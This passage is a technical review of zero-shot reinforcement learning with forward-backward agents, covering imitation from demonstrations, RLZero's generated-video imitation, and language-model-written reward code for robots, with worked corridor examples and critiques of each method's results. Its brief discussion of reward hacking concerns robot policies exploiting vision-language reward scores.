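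More demonstrations helped the pretrained agent very little. With 100 instead of one, the average of B stayed at about 69% and feature matching rose from 51% to 57%. Ordinary cloning improved from 31% to 76%, overtaking most of the zero-shot methods. Pirotta and colleagues think that errors in the pretrained agent limit its performance. The running tasks fit this explanation. The cheetah earned 303 with the average of B, compared with 911 for the expert, and no other way of choosing z did noticeably better than the average of B.

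In a further test, the demonstrations started mid-walk while the agent started from a random position, possibly lying on the floor, so the recording showed how to walk but not how to stand up. The average of B kept 96% of its earlier score because its agent could already stand up. Feature matching kept 78%, and ordinary cloning kept only 48%.

### What averages leave out

Feature matching and the average of B both reduce the expert's behaviour to a few averages, and different behaviours can have the same averages. Suppose one expert in the corridor stays at s2 and another repeatedly paces s1, s2, s3, s2. The pacing expert is at s2 only half the time, but its average position is (0 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1, the same as the stationary expert's. With features (1, x), both have average features (1, 1).

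The corrected formula therefore treats both demonstrations like the goal s2 in the previous section and sends the agent to s1, where neither expert stayed. Feature matching does no better. From s2, the expert who stays has discounted totals of (10, 10). The agent's two useful policies have totals of (10, 0) for the left end and (10, 29) for the right. The search picks the left end because its totals are closer to the expert's.

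More features remove some of the ambiguity. Adding x² distinguishes the two experts, because its average is 1 for the one who stays and 1.5 for the one who paces. If there are as many independent features as states, the averages determine what share of time the expert spent in each state.

Even those shares can miss what the expert was doing. Suppose the corridor's ends join to form a ring, and an expert walks round it clockwise, starting equally often from each state. Averaged over those starts, the expert spends a quarter of its time in each state, and so does an agent that never moves. Pirotta and colleagues therefore compare the expert's future visits with the agent's separately from each state of the demonstration. Starting from s1, the expert's discounted visits to s2, s3, s4 and s1 total 2.9, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.1, while the agent that stays put has 10 at s1 and none elsewhere. In their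 tests, this version of feature matching scored 50.9%, compared with 41.0% for the version that averages over the expert's states before comparing.

### When no fixed reward describes the behaviour

Better features can't ensure that the agent imitates the pacing expert. Suppose the agent can represent every reward in the corridor exactly, and its pretraining data covers the four states equally. The expert spends 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0 of its time in those states, so the made-up reward ρ_e/ρ is 1, 2, 1 and 0. The best policy is to go to s2 and stay, which earns 2 per step, while the expert averages 1.5. The agent therefore stays in s2 instead of pacing like the expert.

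No other reward would work either. Waiting at the best of the three states earns more than pacing unless all three have the same reward. In that case, waiting at any of them earns as much as pacing, so the agent has no reason to pace.

This is because a return is a weighted sum of visits, in which every visit to a state counts the same. Imitation needs an objective that depends on the whole distribution of visits, called a general utility. If the aim is to spend half the time at s2, for example, another visit there helps an agent that is seldom at s2 and harms one that is always there. Exploring as evenly as possible is another such objective.

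A standard agent also lacks the right policy. An agent with no memory of where it came from can pace only by choosing at random between left and right at s2. This reproduces the shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, though not the strict order. But π_z always takes the action with the highest value, so it takes the same action at s2 every time.

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that the agent also learns random policies. The agent, soft FB, earns a bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable its actions are. The length of z sets the size of the bonus. At length 0 the policy acts completely at random, and it becomes deterministic as the length approaches 1.

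They prove that, for any differentiable objective on the distribution of visits, an ideal soft FB agent has a z whose policy comes arbitrarily close to the best possible result.

- Take any policy π that gives every action some chance. If the reward for taking action a in state s is ln π(a | s), and the agent also earns the entropy bonus, its total is never above zero, and it reaches zero only by acting exactly like π. Some z therefore stands for π.
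- If the best policy never takes certain actions, mix in a small share α of random ones. The distribution of visits then changes by at most 2α/(1 − γ), which shrinks to nothing with α.

The theorem doesn't show how to find z, and it requires task vectors of unlimited length. It also uses rewards that depend on actions, while the networks Bagatella and colleagues trained represent only visits to states.

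To choose z, the program draws 1,024 candidates at random, estimates which states each candidate's policy would visit, and keeps the one that scores best on the objective. It can estimate the visits from F and B or with a separately trained generative network, which was more reliable in a small test world.

In the small test world, the agent makes one move to a point on a plane and stays there. One expert spread its moves evenly along a line. Soft FB scored 0.83 out of 1 at imitating this expert, and the standard agent scored 0.77. At exploring evenly, Soft FB scored 0.90 and the standard agent scored 0.37.

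In the four environments Pirotta and colleagues used, the experts were agents trained for one task, with random noise added to their actions. The table shows the KL divergence between the agent's state visits and the expert's, which is 0 for a perfect match. The random-policy column is for a forward-backward policy chosen without reference to the expert.

| Environment | States: random policy | States: standard | States: soft FB | States and actions: standard | States and actions: soft FB |
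|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| Cheetah | 6.5 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Four-legged | 5.5 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 6.3 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 1.4 |

The gain is huge when the comparison includes actions and small when it covers only states. On states, the standard agent was hardly better than a random policy, so the search had little basis for choosing between candidates in these tests. The gap on actions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it was just as large when the expert had no noise. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that a policy with some randomness can more easily reach a low divergence, since a deterministic policy that is slightly off overlaps very little with the expert. They didn't report what the imitators earned on the expert's own task, so these figures don't show whether soft FB walks more like the expert. Soft FB can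 still maximize ordinary rewards, averaging 702 on the walker, about the same as the standard agent.

### Imperfect demonstrations

Hesitation in a demonstration can convey the wrong goal. Suppose a person wants the agent to go to s4, but she records herself waiting at s1 for seven steps and then walking to s4 in three. Her average position is 0.6, which is below the middle of the corridor, so the average of B sends the agent to s1. Cloning over z also picks s1, since staying there matches seven of her ten actions. This is a statement error, and perfect features wouldn't fix it, because s1 is the state she visited most. An agent that follows the recording as a moving goal would copy the wait but then arrive at s4, if it could reach each goal exactly.

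Small random slips do less damage. If a demonstrator walks to s4 and once steps back by mistake, the policy that goes right still fits her actions best, and it doesn't include the slip. Pirotta and colleagues note that every π_z is trained to be nearly optimal for some reward, which narrows the search to purposeful behaviour. Soft FB weakens this advantage because it can represent the slips too, so when the expert is noisy, matching the recording more closely may produce behaviour further from what the person wanted. Pirotta and colleagues tested only skilled experts, so we don't know how well their methods work with ordinary human demonstrators.

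Some demonstrations show motions the agent's body cannot perform. Pirotta and colleagues joined still poses of the walker, such as kneeling, a headstand and a bridge, into sequences that switched pose instantly every 100 steps. No policy can switch that fast, and a single z cannot represent a changing series of poses, so they tested only agents that follow moving goals. They scored each agent by the time it spent close to the current pose, as a percentage of the time achieved by an agent trained on that pose alone. The forward-backward agent scored 49.5%, the goal-conditioned agent 50.8%, and a transformer trained to continue recorded paths 17.6%. The forward-backward agent moved between poses without any demonstration of how to do so.

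Demonstrations can also include states that the agent's pretraining data never contained, where the ratio ρ_e/ρ is infinite. Averaging B over the demonstrations still produces a z, but B was not trained on these states, so its output for them is extrapolation, and the pretraining data doesn't show how to reach them. The capped reward ρ_e/(ρ + ρ_e) is 1 for these states, which avoids the infinity but still relies on extrapolation. None of the tests deliberately removed the expert's states from the pretraining data. The baselines give indirect evidence that coverage matters, since DemoDICE scored 11.9% on exploration data but did far better on standard datasets that include skilled behaviour.

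### Preferences between recordings

People who can't perform a task can often tell which of two attempts is better. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use such comparisons to choose z for a forward-backward agent. In the standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers recording A to recording B is e^R(A)/(e^R(A) + e^R(B)), where R is a recording's total reward. If we use the implied reward for R, each comparison gives evidence about z. In the corridor, for example, preferring a recording of waiting at s2 to one of waiting at s3 lowers the slope, and the agent goes to s1. Yang and colleagues show that fitting this model for a forward-backward agent amounts to a known form of contrastive learning, which pulls z towards the preferred recordings and away from the others. They then fine-tune the agent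 on the same comparisons, so the full method goes beyond zero-shot learning. They report that it needs fewer comparisons than earlier methods that learn from stored data.

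## Language turned into imagined video and imitated

Recording a demonstration requires a person or program that can already do the task. A written instruction avoids this requirement, but a pretrained agent has no formula for turning a sentence into a task vector. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) generates a short video from the sentence, finds real states that look like the video's frames, and treats those states as a demonstration. The policy is ready about 25 seconds later.

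### From "do lunges" to a task vector

When a user types "do lunges" for the simulated two-legged walker, RLZero first needs a video of the walker doing lunges. Its video generator follows the design in *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) and relies on InternVideo2, a model trained on internet videos and text. InternVideo2 turns a clip or a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers, and matching clips and sentences get similar embeddings. Before any instruction is given, RLZero embeds clips of the agent's own exploration and trains the generator to redraw each clip from its embedding, so the clips need no written descriptions. At test time, RLZero gives the generator the embedding of "do lunges" instead, and the generator draws 32 frames of a walker.

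Sentence embeddings lie in a somewhat different region from video clip embeddings, so a small network called an aligner corrects them. It is trained to recover clip embeddings from copies with random noise added. If the embedding of "do lunges" falls within the range of noise around a lunging clip's embedding, the aligner moves it to that embedding, but the sentence embedding may fall outside that range.

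The drawn frames are images, but the walker's policy needs 24 numbers for its joint positions and speeds. The program therefore searches the images saved from 5 million steps of exploration. It embeds the drawn and saved images with SigLIP, an image-and-text model, picks the saved image with the most similar embedding, and looks up the body readings stored with it. It compares short runs of frames, usually about three, because one image doesn't show speed. This search takes most of the 25 seconds.

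The last step is to average B over the 32 matched states, with the same formula that Pirotta and colleagues used for demonstrations. Because the search returns only states from the pretraining data, B doesn't have to extrapolate.

### The reward behind the last step

As with a demonstration, averaging B pursues the reward ρ_E/ρ, where ρ again describes the pretraining data and ρ_E now describes the matched states. Sikchi and colleagues justify it with a theorem about the KL divergence between ρ_π, the states a policy visits, and ρ_E. This divergence is the average of ln(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the policy's states. Since ln(ρ_π/ρ_E) = −ln(ρ_E/ρ) + ln(ρ_π/ρ), we get

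KL(ρ_π, ρ_E) = −(average of ln(ρ_E/ρ) under π) + KL(ρ_π, ρ).

The theorem replaces the last term with a larger one that also compares actions, which turns the equation into an upper bound. A policy that earns a lot of the reward ln(ρ_E/ρ) while staying close to the data must therefore behave much like the agent in the video.

RLZero then drops the last term. Sikchi and colleagues argue that an agent trained on stored data can only produce behaviour the data supports, so it needs no penalty for leaving the data. But that term also keeps the agent from staying in one spot to collect reward. Suppose the video shows the pacing expert from the previous section, who repeats s1, s2, s3, s2, and the data again covers the four corridor states equally. The reward ln(ρ_E/ρ) is 0 at s1 and s3, 0.69 at s2 and minus infinity at s4.

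| Policy | Average reward | KL from the data | KL from the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace as in the video | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Stay at s2 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The full equation favours pacing, but the reward alone favours standing still. Both policies stay within the data, so the argument for dropping the term doesn't help.

RLZero also drops the logarithm. Estimating ln(ρ_E/ρ) requires training an extra network for every instruction to tell the matched states from the rest of the data, while the plain ratio only needs the average of B. The theorem doesn't cover the plain ratio, which Sikchi and colleagues call a heuristic. It ranks the states in the same order but gives 0 instead of minus infinity to a state the video never shows, so the agent loses little by passing through one. The two versions performed about equally well in their test, where the one with the extra network won 82.4%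 of its comparisons and the simpler one 83.2%.

### Twenty-five instructions and a model as judge

The language test used seven instructions for the walker and six each for the cheetah, the four-legged robot and a flat humanoid figure called Stickman. They included "run like a human", "bunny hop" and "headstand". Most of these have no true reward, so GPT-4o, a model that can read images, compared a video from each method with one from a fixed base agent and chose the one that better matched the instruction. With five random seeds, this gave 125 comparisons per method.

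The base agent and three of the baselines use a model's score as the reward. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple form of this, in which the reward at every step is the similarity between the embeddings of the sentence and the current image. The simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses perfectly, including kneeling and the splits, but it never learned to cross its arms, which looks much like ordinary standing. The results depended heavily on the image model and the graphics. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of four models, and success rose from 36% to 91% when the team recoloured the simulator to look more realistic.

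All the methods in the RLZero test had the same stored data, and none could gather more. They differ in what they do after receiving the sentence. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the base agent, TD3 trained on SigLIP's image scores.

| Method | What it does at test time | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged | Stickman | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLZero | Draws a video, matches states, averages B | 91 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 83.2 |
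| GenRL | Trains a new policy inside a learned simulator | 83 | 70 | 80 | 73 | 76.8 |
| IQL, image scores | Trains a new policy on the stored data | 71 | 63 | 43 | 23 | 51.2 |
| IQL, video scores | Trains a new policy on the stored data | 66 | 53 | 37 | 20 | 44.8 |
| TD3, video scores | Trains a new policy on the stored data | 37 | 30 | 57 | 37 | 40.0 |

GenRL and RLZero both start from an imagined target. GenRL then trains separately for each instruction, rewarding states in its learned simulator that resemble the target. This training took three to five hours per task in this test, though Mazzaglia and colleagues report that a version of GenRL that loads no stored data often finishes within 30 minutes. RLZero won 104 comparisons and GenRL won 96, but GPT-4o never compared the two directly, and with so few comparisons the gap could easily be chance. RLZero's stronger result is that it matched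 GenRL in 25 seconds.

Beating the base agent is also a weak test. Mazzaglia and colleagues evaluated agents on tasks with known rewards, using a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 1. TD3 with image scores reached 0.23 and GenRL reached 0.80. Their data included recordings of agents trained on those tasks, so the figures don't carry over exactly.

The judging has weaknesses too. Sikchi and colleagues didn't check GPT-4o's verdicts against human ones, though they cite work that found a correlation of up to 79.3% between such models' verdicts and people's. GPT-4o received every eighth frame, up to a limit of 64 frames, so its input covered at most about half of each episode.

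A separate measure is each method's return on the reward ρ_E/ρ, which averaged 295 for RLZero, 246 for GenRL and 115 for the base agent. However, this reward comes from the states that RLZero matched, and RLZero is the only method that optimises it. The result supports the imitation step but doesn't show whether the behaviour fits the sentence. For "do lunges", GenRL scored higher than RLZero (485 against 378), and both won all five comparisons.

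### Imitating videos of other bodies

Because the search only compares pictures, a user can skip the generator and supply a video of a different body. Sikchi and colleagues tried 17 clips from YouTube and AI video tools, ten for Stickman and seven for a three-dimensional humanoid. The clips included yoga poses, a wikiHow cartwheel animation and a cat doing a handstand. The baseline, SMODICE, received the same matched states and trained a new policy for every clip. RLZero beat SMODICE in 40 of 50 comparisons on Stickman and all 35 on the humanoid.

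SMODICE scored close to zero on four of the seven humanoid clips, so beating it on those clips is weak evidence. The humanoid agent had also pretrained alongside recordings of human movement, an advantage the Stickman agent didn't have. Most of the clips show a held pose, which a single goal state could have specified. RLZero lost most of its comparisons on two Stickman clips, a backflip position and the downward-facing dog.

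### Where the failures begin

The method can fail because the generated video is bad. The generator has only 43 million parameters, and it produced unusable videos for "kick" on the walker and "bunny hop" on the four-legged robot. It is also sensitive to wording, as are model-scored rewards. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction can make a reward model contradict itself about the same trajectory. Sikchi and colleagues chose their instructions partly for what the generator could draw, so the 83.2% leaves out many video failures. The user can catch these failures by watching the video before the robot moves, as with GenRL.

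The search can also match a good frame to the wrong state. SigLIP sometimes matched the background instead of the body. The walker's head and legs look almost the same, so the search sometimes returned a pose with the two swapped. The search also returns a state even when the data contains nothing like the frame. This was a risk for Stickman, whose 10 million steps of undirected exploration contained few meaningful movements, so the team added 2 million steps from agents trained with rewards for basic tasks such as running.

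Even perfect frames can produce a useless reward. If the user asks the corridor agent to walk from s1 to s4, the video shows one frame in each state, and the data covers the states equally, then ρ_E/ρ is 1 everywhere and the agent has no reason to move. The robots avoid this failure because their states include speeds, so a video of walking gives a high reward to states with forward movement. A lunge is harder because it goes down and comes up again, and an agent could collect most of the reward by holding one position. The matched states can also come from different episodes, so that no body could move from one to the next in a single step. Sikchi and colleagues describe the last step as finding the closest feasible sequence, but averaging B discards the order of the states.

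These are all translation errors, but agent error also matters. When the team replaced the forward-backward agent with one that learns its features by another method, Proto Successor Measures, the win rate on the 19 instructions for the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot fell from 84.2% to 71.6%. On "run like a human" it fell from five wins in five to two. None of the tests measures how much each step loses, because there is no true reward to compare against.

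### Does imitation avoid reward hacking?

An agent hacks a reward when it earns a high score without doing what the person wanted. Sikchi and colleagues argue that rewards scored by a model "can be hacked", while imitation avoids this problem because it has a unique solution that matches the imagined behaviour.

The criticism of model-scored rewards is well supported. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a robot to assemble a nut with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The model often reported success too early, and the policy collected high rewards without ever finishing the task. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robots, gave full marks while the gripper was still holding a toy monkey above the towel, but only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened the drawer. Early reports of success may be the more harmful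 mistake, since *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false rewards slowed learning more than missing ones did.

Reward hacking can also occur while a policy's success rate rises. In *CriticHack* (2026), training against a reward model raised success at opening a drawer by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. Training moves a policy towards any outcome that scores higher than the failures it replaces, which can include an attempt on the wrong object even when the reward model scores a real success higher still.

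RLZero's results also suggest that the baselines had a poor reward. Sikchi and colleagues measured how similar each method's videos were to the instructions. IQL with video scores had the highest average, 0.936, compared with 0.933 for RLZero and 0.908 for the base agent, but it won only 44.8% of its comparisons. The team found that the similarity was often high for behaviour quite unlike the instruction, and advised against using it as a measure. The problem looks more like a reward that barely distinguishes good behaviour from bad than one that the policies learned to exploit.

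The harm from such a reward depends on the training method. Mazzaglia and colleagues used video scores to train one agent on the stored data, which reached 0.41 of expert level, and another inside a learned simulator, which reached 0.70. GenRL maximizes a model-scored reward, the similarity to its imagined target, and it won nearly as many comparisons as RLZero. These results don't support the idea that RLZero does well because it avoids such rewards.

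The claim of a unique solution holds for the full divergence, which is zero only when the policy visits states in exactly the video's proportions. RLZero drops part of that divergence and maximizes a reward, so standing still at s2 earns more reward than pacing. RLZero also still relies on a model's score. It searches millions of images for the most similar ones, so it is likely to select some that SigLIP scores wrongly, such as matches on the background. It has less room to exploit these mistakes than a policy trained for hours against the score, because it chooses only 32 states and all of them are real. RLZero therefore probably reduces one kind of hacking, but its tests can't confirm this because they had no true reward. Each scene also contained a single body with nothing to handle, so the wrong-object failure in *CriticHack* could not occur.

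### Using the sentence's embedding directly

If a sentence already has an embedding, the program might be able to compute z from it without generating a video. Sikchi and colleagues tested this on the walker. They ran the agent with random task vectors, cut the results into eight-frame clips, and trained a small network to predict the average of B over a clip's states from the clip's embedding. They chose this target over the original z because many task vectors can produce the same policy (as every upward slope does in the corridor), so one clip would have many right answers. At test time, they gave the network the aligned embedding of the sentence. The win rate fell from 91.4% to 65.7%, and the agent won only one comparison in five on "run like a human".

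*Text-to-3D Policy* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a generic language embedding lacks. Its instructions share wording but differ in an amount or a place, such as how far to push an object. The system, T3DP, isn't a zero-shot agent, because it learns from expert demonstrations of each kind of task. It must then follow instructions with new values without further training.

On a task where a robot arm had to reach a point, the policy succeeded 55.0% of the time when it could see the target and had no instruction. When it couldn't see the target but had an instruction giving its location, it succeeded only 12.7% of the time. The embeddings from CLIP, the starting language model, also poorly reflected how instructions relate. The distance between two instructions' embeddings had a correlation of only 0.37 with the difference in their meaning, such as the distance between two target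 positions.

T3DP ties the embeddings to behaviour in two stages. First, a network takes part of a demonstration, including its rewards, and compresses it into a vector, from which a decoder predicts the reward at other moments. The FRE encoder does something similar with labelled states. T3DP then adjusts the language model so that each instruction's embedding matches its own demonstration better than it matches the other demonstrations in the batch.

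A match between whole instructions and whole demonstrations tends to lose the one word that matters, so T3DP also compares each word j with each moment i. If c_ij is the similarity between them, the score for moment i is

(1/β) · ln(average over words of e^(β·c_ij)),

which lies close to the best match when β is large. Suppose a moment matches one word out of ten with similarity 0.9 and the rest with 0. A plain average gives 0.09, while this formula with β = 20 gives 0.78. The program also does the reverse, scoring each word against all the moments.

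The table gives success rates in percent on instructions with new values. Meta-World and RoboTwin are sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, and each column is an average over five kinds of task.

| What the policy receives | Meta-World | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 16.2 | 7.2 |
| Generic embedding | 19.1 | 24.0 |
| Embedding matched to whole demonstrations | 36.1 | 30.8 |
| T3DP | 50.3 | 41.8 |

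The generic embedding added 3 points on Meta-World and 17 on RoboTwin, so it carries some usable information. On Meta-World, T3DP led whole-demonstration matching by 8.5 points with 10 training instructions per task, 14 with 20, and 7 with 40 (76.4% against 69.2%). On a real robot arm, T3DP succeeded in 26 of 40 trials and whole-demonstration matching in 19.

T3DP needs demonstrations with rewards, which many robot datasets lack. Yang, Wu and colleagues also tested it only on fixed sentence templates and kinds of task it had trained on. RLZero doesn't need demonstrations with rewards, but it starts from the same sort of generic embedding that did badly here. Its instructions name kinds of movement, such as "dance" or "jump high", but never specify an amount. Its results therefore don't show whether the generator would produce different videos for a jump of 20 centimetres and one of 40.

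## Language turned into reward code

A program can specify the height of a jump as a number, and language models write programs well. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to turn instructions into reward terms. A planner started moving the robot as soon as the reward was ready.

### Rewards for a planner

The rewards all have the form

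R = −(w₁r₁² + w₂r₂² + …).

Each r is the gap between a measured quantity and its target, such as the robot's body height minus its target height, and w sets how much that gap matters. People wrote the list of terms in advance and chose weights that gave them roughly equal influence. GPT-4 only set the targets and switched off the terms it didn't need. Yu and colleagues say that this fixed list made the system more stable but less flexible. For example, it couldn't handle a reward that changes over time.

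GPT-4 first acted as the "Motion Descriptor", filling in a form about the movement with blanks for the torso's height and tilt, the direction the robot should face and the position of each foot. It then acted as the "Reward Coder", turning the completed form into function calls that set the targets. For a four-legged robot to stand on its back feet like a human, the form must specify a torso tilt of about 90 degrees and a height of about 0.65 metres (the height is given in the prompt).

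The planner, MuJoCo MPC, uses a simulator to search for a sequence of actions with a high reward. It carries out the first action and then searches again from the new state. A zero-shot agent instead uses a family of policies that it learned before it had a task, so it needs no simulator at test time. The planner uses the reward exactly as written, which avoids the error of translating it into a task vector, but it looks only a limited time ahead and may miss the best plan.

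Yu and colleagues tested nine tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and eight on a simulated arm with a many-jointed hand. GPT-4 wrote ten responses for each task, and the team ran each one 50 times. They report that the system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 called ready-made movements instead of setting rewards. The 90% probably comes from their pass-rate curve, which counts a task as solved if the best of several programs solves it, so a user who runs a single program should expect a lower success rate. The result is from 2023, and much stronger language models now exist.

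The form was important because, without it, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. That reward described success correctly, but it failed because nothing in it guided the planner to the handle.

### Rewards for training a policy

Most research on rewards written by language models uses them to train a new policy. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model receives the environment's source code and writes candidate reward functions. Eureka trains policies on these functions and keeps the best function. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes how Eureka then turns the training statistics into written feedback, which the language model uses to improve the reward.

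*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) compares Eureka, which revises its rewards, with a language model that writes its reward in a single pass from the environment's code and a description of the task. On six hand-manipulation tasks, the single-pass rewards did worse, especially when the task was long or involved fast movement. The paper's own method also writes the reward only once, but it first gives the language model causal information about the task, and it did about as well as Eureka.

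In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a more structured kind of reward code called a reward machine, which is a set of subtasks with rules for moving from one to the next. In a puzzle with locked doors, one subtask might be to collect a key and the next to open a door, with a small reward for completing each. The model also writes short functions that detect events such as picking up the key. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct it before training starts.

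With reward machines written by GPT-4o, agents solved three long grid puzzles on which every baseline failed to make progress. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. These results are weaker evidence that the generated rewards are accurate than they seem, because the agent also receives the environment's own correct reward during training, which can counteract mistakes in the generated one. A person who types a new instruction to a zero-shot agent has no correct reward to add.

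In a larger test of accuracy, open models of various sizes wrote reward machines for 1,000 grid tasks, and larger models produced correct ones more reliably. However, the judge was Qwen3, a language model from one of the families under test. It scored the text of the programs, so the test doesn't show how agents would behave under them.

Eureka and ARM-FM both train a policy on the reward code. Training is slow, but it gives people and programs a chance to detect and revise a wrong reward, whereas a zero-shot agent normally acts on the first version.

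### Rewards for a pretrained agent

Reward code can score a stored sample of states, and the formula from the section on reward samples then uses the scores to compute the task vector. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) do this with 400,000 states for a forward-backward agent that controls the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They describe their policy as "receptive to language prompts", but they defined their 24 test rewards themselves and say they used language models only to polish the paper's wording.

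*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) did connect the two. BFM-Zero's backward map receives only the robot's own body, so a reward for moving a door or a cube depends on information the map never receives, as *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out. Two rewards that differ only in where a box should go can therefore produce the same behaviour. Xu and colleagues added networks that also receive the positions and movements of objects, trained them on recordings of people handling things, and left the original body networks unchanged.

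The other problem is that one z is a single command, while a task such as carrying a box, putting it down and kicking it has an order. In InterEvolve the language model writes a list of stages, each with its own reward code and a condition for moving on. At every control step, the program scores a fixed bank of states with the current stage's reward and computes

z ∝ Σ r(s) · e^(β·r(s)) · B(s).

This weighting towards high scores is the one that beat plain least squares on the simulated humanoid with 45 tasks.

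InterEvolve then revises the program. The language model proposes new stages and reward terms, and a numerical search tunes the constants with 192 simulated attempts per proposal. InterEvolve tests the best candidate on another 192 attempts and replaces the current program only if the improvement is larger than the noise between runs. Each revision therefore requires a batch of simulated attempts, whereas Eureka would need to train a policy. The search is not strictly zero-shot, because it requires a simulator and many trials for each new task.

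Xu and colleagues report that success increases with further revisions, and that human-designed rewards leave much of the agent's ability unused. The networks don't change during the search, so if a task fails with the first program and reliably succeeds with a later one, the agent already had a suitable policy, and the failure came from the reward or its translation into z.

### "Walk forward slowly without raising the arms"

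Suppose a person gives this instruction to a humanoid like the G1 and a language model writes the following code.

```python
def reward(state):
    slow = 0.2 < state.forward_speed < 0.4
    arms_down = max(state.left_wrist_height,
                    state.right_wrist_height) < 0.9
    return 1.0 if slow and arms_down else 0.0
```

The instruction contains no numbers, so the model had to supply them. Its numbers are reasonable compared with those of Li and colleagues, who use 0.3 metres per second for a slow walk and count wrists at 0.6 to 0.8 metres as low and above 1 metre as medium.

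To see what happens to the reward when it is turned into z, suppose the sample contains equal numbers of six kinds of state. The robot is still, walks at 0.3 metres per second or walks at 0.6, and at each speed its arms are either down or raised. The first agent has three features: a constant, the speed v, and u, which is 1 if the arms are raised and 0 if not. The second agent also has v².

| Speed | Arms | Label from the code | Implied reward, three features | Implied reward, with v² |
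|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | down | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | down | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | down | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0 | raised | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 0.3 | raised | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | raised | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |

For the first agent, least squares gives z = (0.33, 0, −0.33). The rewarded speed is in the middle of the range, like s2 in the corridor, so the weight on speed is zero. The agent keeps its arms down and has no reason to walk.

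The second agent gets z = (0.17, 3.33, −5.56, −0.33), and its implied reward is correctly highest for walking slowly with lowered arms. But the code rewards only states that meet both conditions, while the fit adds a separate score for each. Walking slowly with raised arms therefore scores 0.33 and standing still with lowered arms scores 0.17, although the code gives both 0. An agent that finds it hard to walk with its arms down may walk with them up, which the person ruled out.

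BFM-Zero's task vector has 256 entries, so it can express far more than these two agents can. It may still handle sharp limits poorly. Li and colleagues describe the features of a forward-backward agent as low-frequency, meaning they change gradually from state to state, so they are likely to blur a cut-off at 0.4 metres per second. A reward that falls off gradually on either side of the target should lose less detail.

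Other mistakes are in the code itself, before the fit. A robot that crawls on its hands and knees at 0.3 metres per second gets the full reward because its wrists are near the floor. The language model left out the requirement that the hips stay high, which distinguishes walking from crawling. Li and colleagues include a height in their own walking rewards. Their agent might walk upright without it, because its training also favours movements that resemble recordings of people. The mistake would then go unnoticed until somebody gave the same code to a different agent.

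Generated reward code can also get units wrong. The sensor readings that BFM-Zero's policy receives include the body's turning speed divided by four. If a language model mistook that entry for the actual speed and rewarded a value of 0.5 radians per second, the reward would favor turning at 2 radians per second. In the prompts for *Language to Rewards*, the form uses degrees but some of the functions take radians, so a 90 copied without conversion would be treated as 90 radians, which is more than 14 full turns. The example code in the prompt includes the conversion, which probably prevents most such errors.

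Units also matter when a reward adds several terms together. Suppose the code subtracts the squared errors in speed, measured in metres per second, and wrist height, measured in centimetres. Standing still lowers the reward by 0.09, while holding the wrists 2 centimetres too high lowers it by 4. A robot that stands still with its wrists in the right place scores much better than one that walks correctly with its wrists slightly off. If the height were in metres, the same wrist error would lower the reward by 0.0004. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the terms themselves, but a model that writes a reward from scratch has to balance them itself.

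Sometimes the reward code is correct but the agent cannot represent what the code describes. One of Yu and colleagues' tasks was to turn the robot towards the sunrise, which means facing east. BFM-Zero expresses states relative to the direction the robot is facing, so its features don't encode where east is. Code for walking towards the sunrise would run without errors but produce a z unrelated to the sunrise.

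### Checking the code before the robot moves

People can catch many of these mistakes in reward code before the robot moves. They can read the code, unlike a score from a vision-language model, and run it on states for which they know the right answer. The code above would return 1 on a recording of crawling, revealing the missing condition. They can also quickly check pictures of the states with the highest rewards. Someone who finds a mistake can change one line and compute a new z without any new training.

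Comparing the labels with φ(s)·z would then show that the first agent's implied reward does not depend on speed. If both checks pass and the robot still does the wrong thing, the most likely cause is agent error. These causes are harder to tell apart with a sentence embedding or a generated video.

Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making*, make a similar argument about search and rescue. Their system converts spoken reports into numbers and keeps the language model out of decision-making, so engineers can tell whether a failure came from a misunderstood report or from bad control. On messy reports in which speakers corrected themselves, it extracted the right information 91–100% of the time, compared with 20–36% for simple pattern matching.

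Their system also turns some reports into constraints, which remove unsafe options. A zero-shot agent that receives only z has no input for constraints, so it can only treat "without raising the arms" as a preference to weigh against walking.

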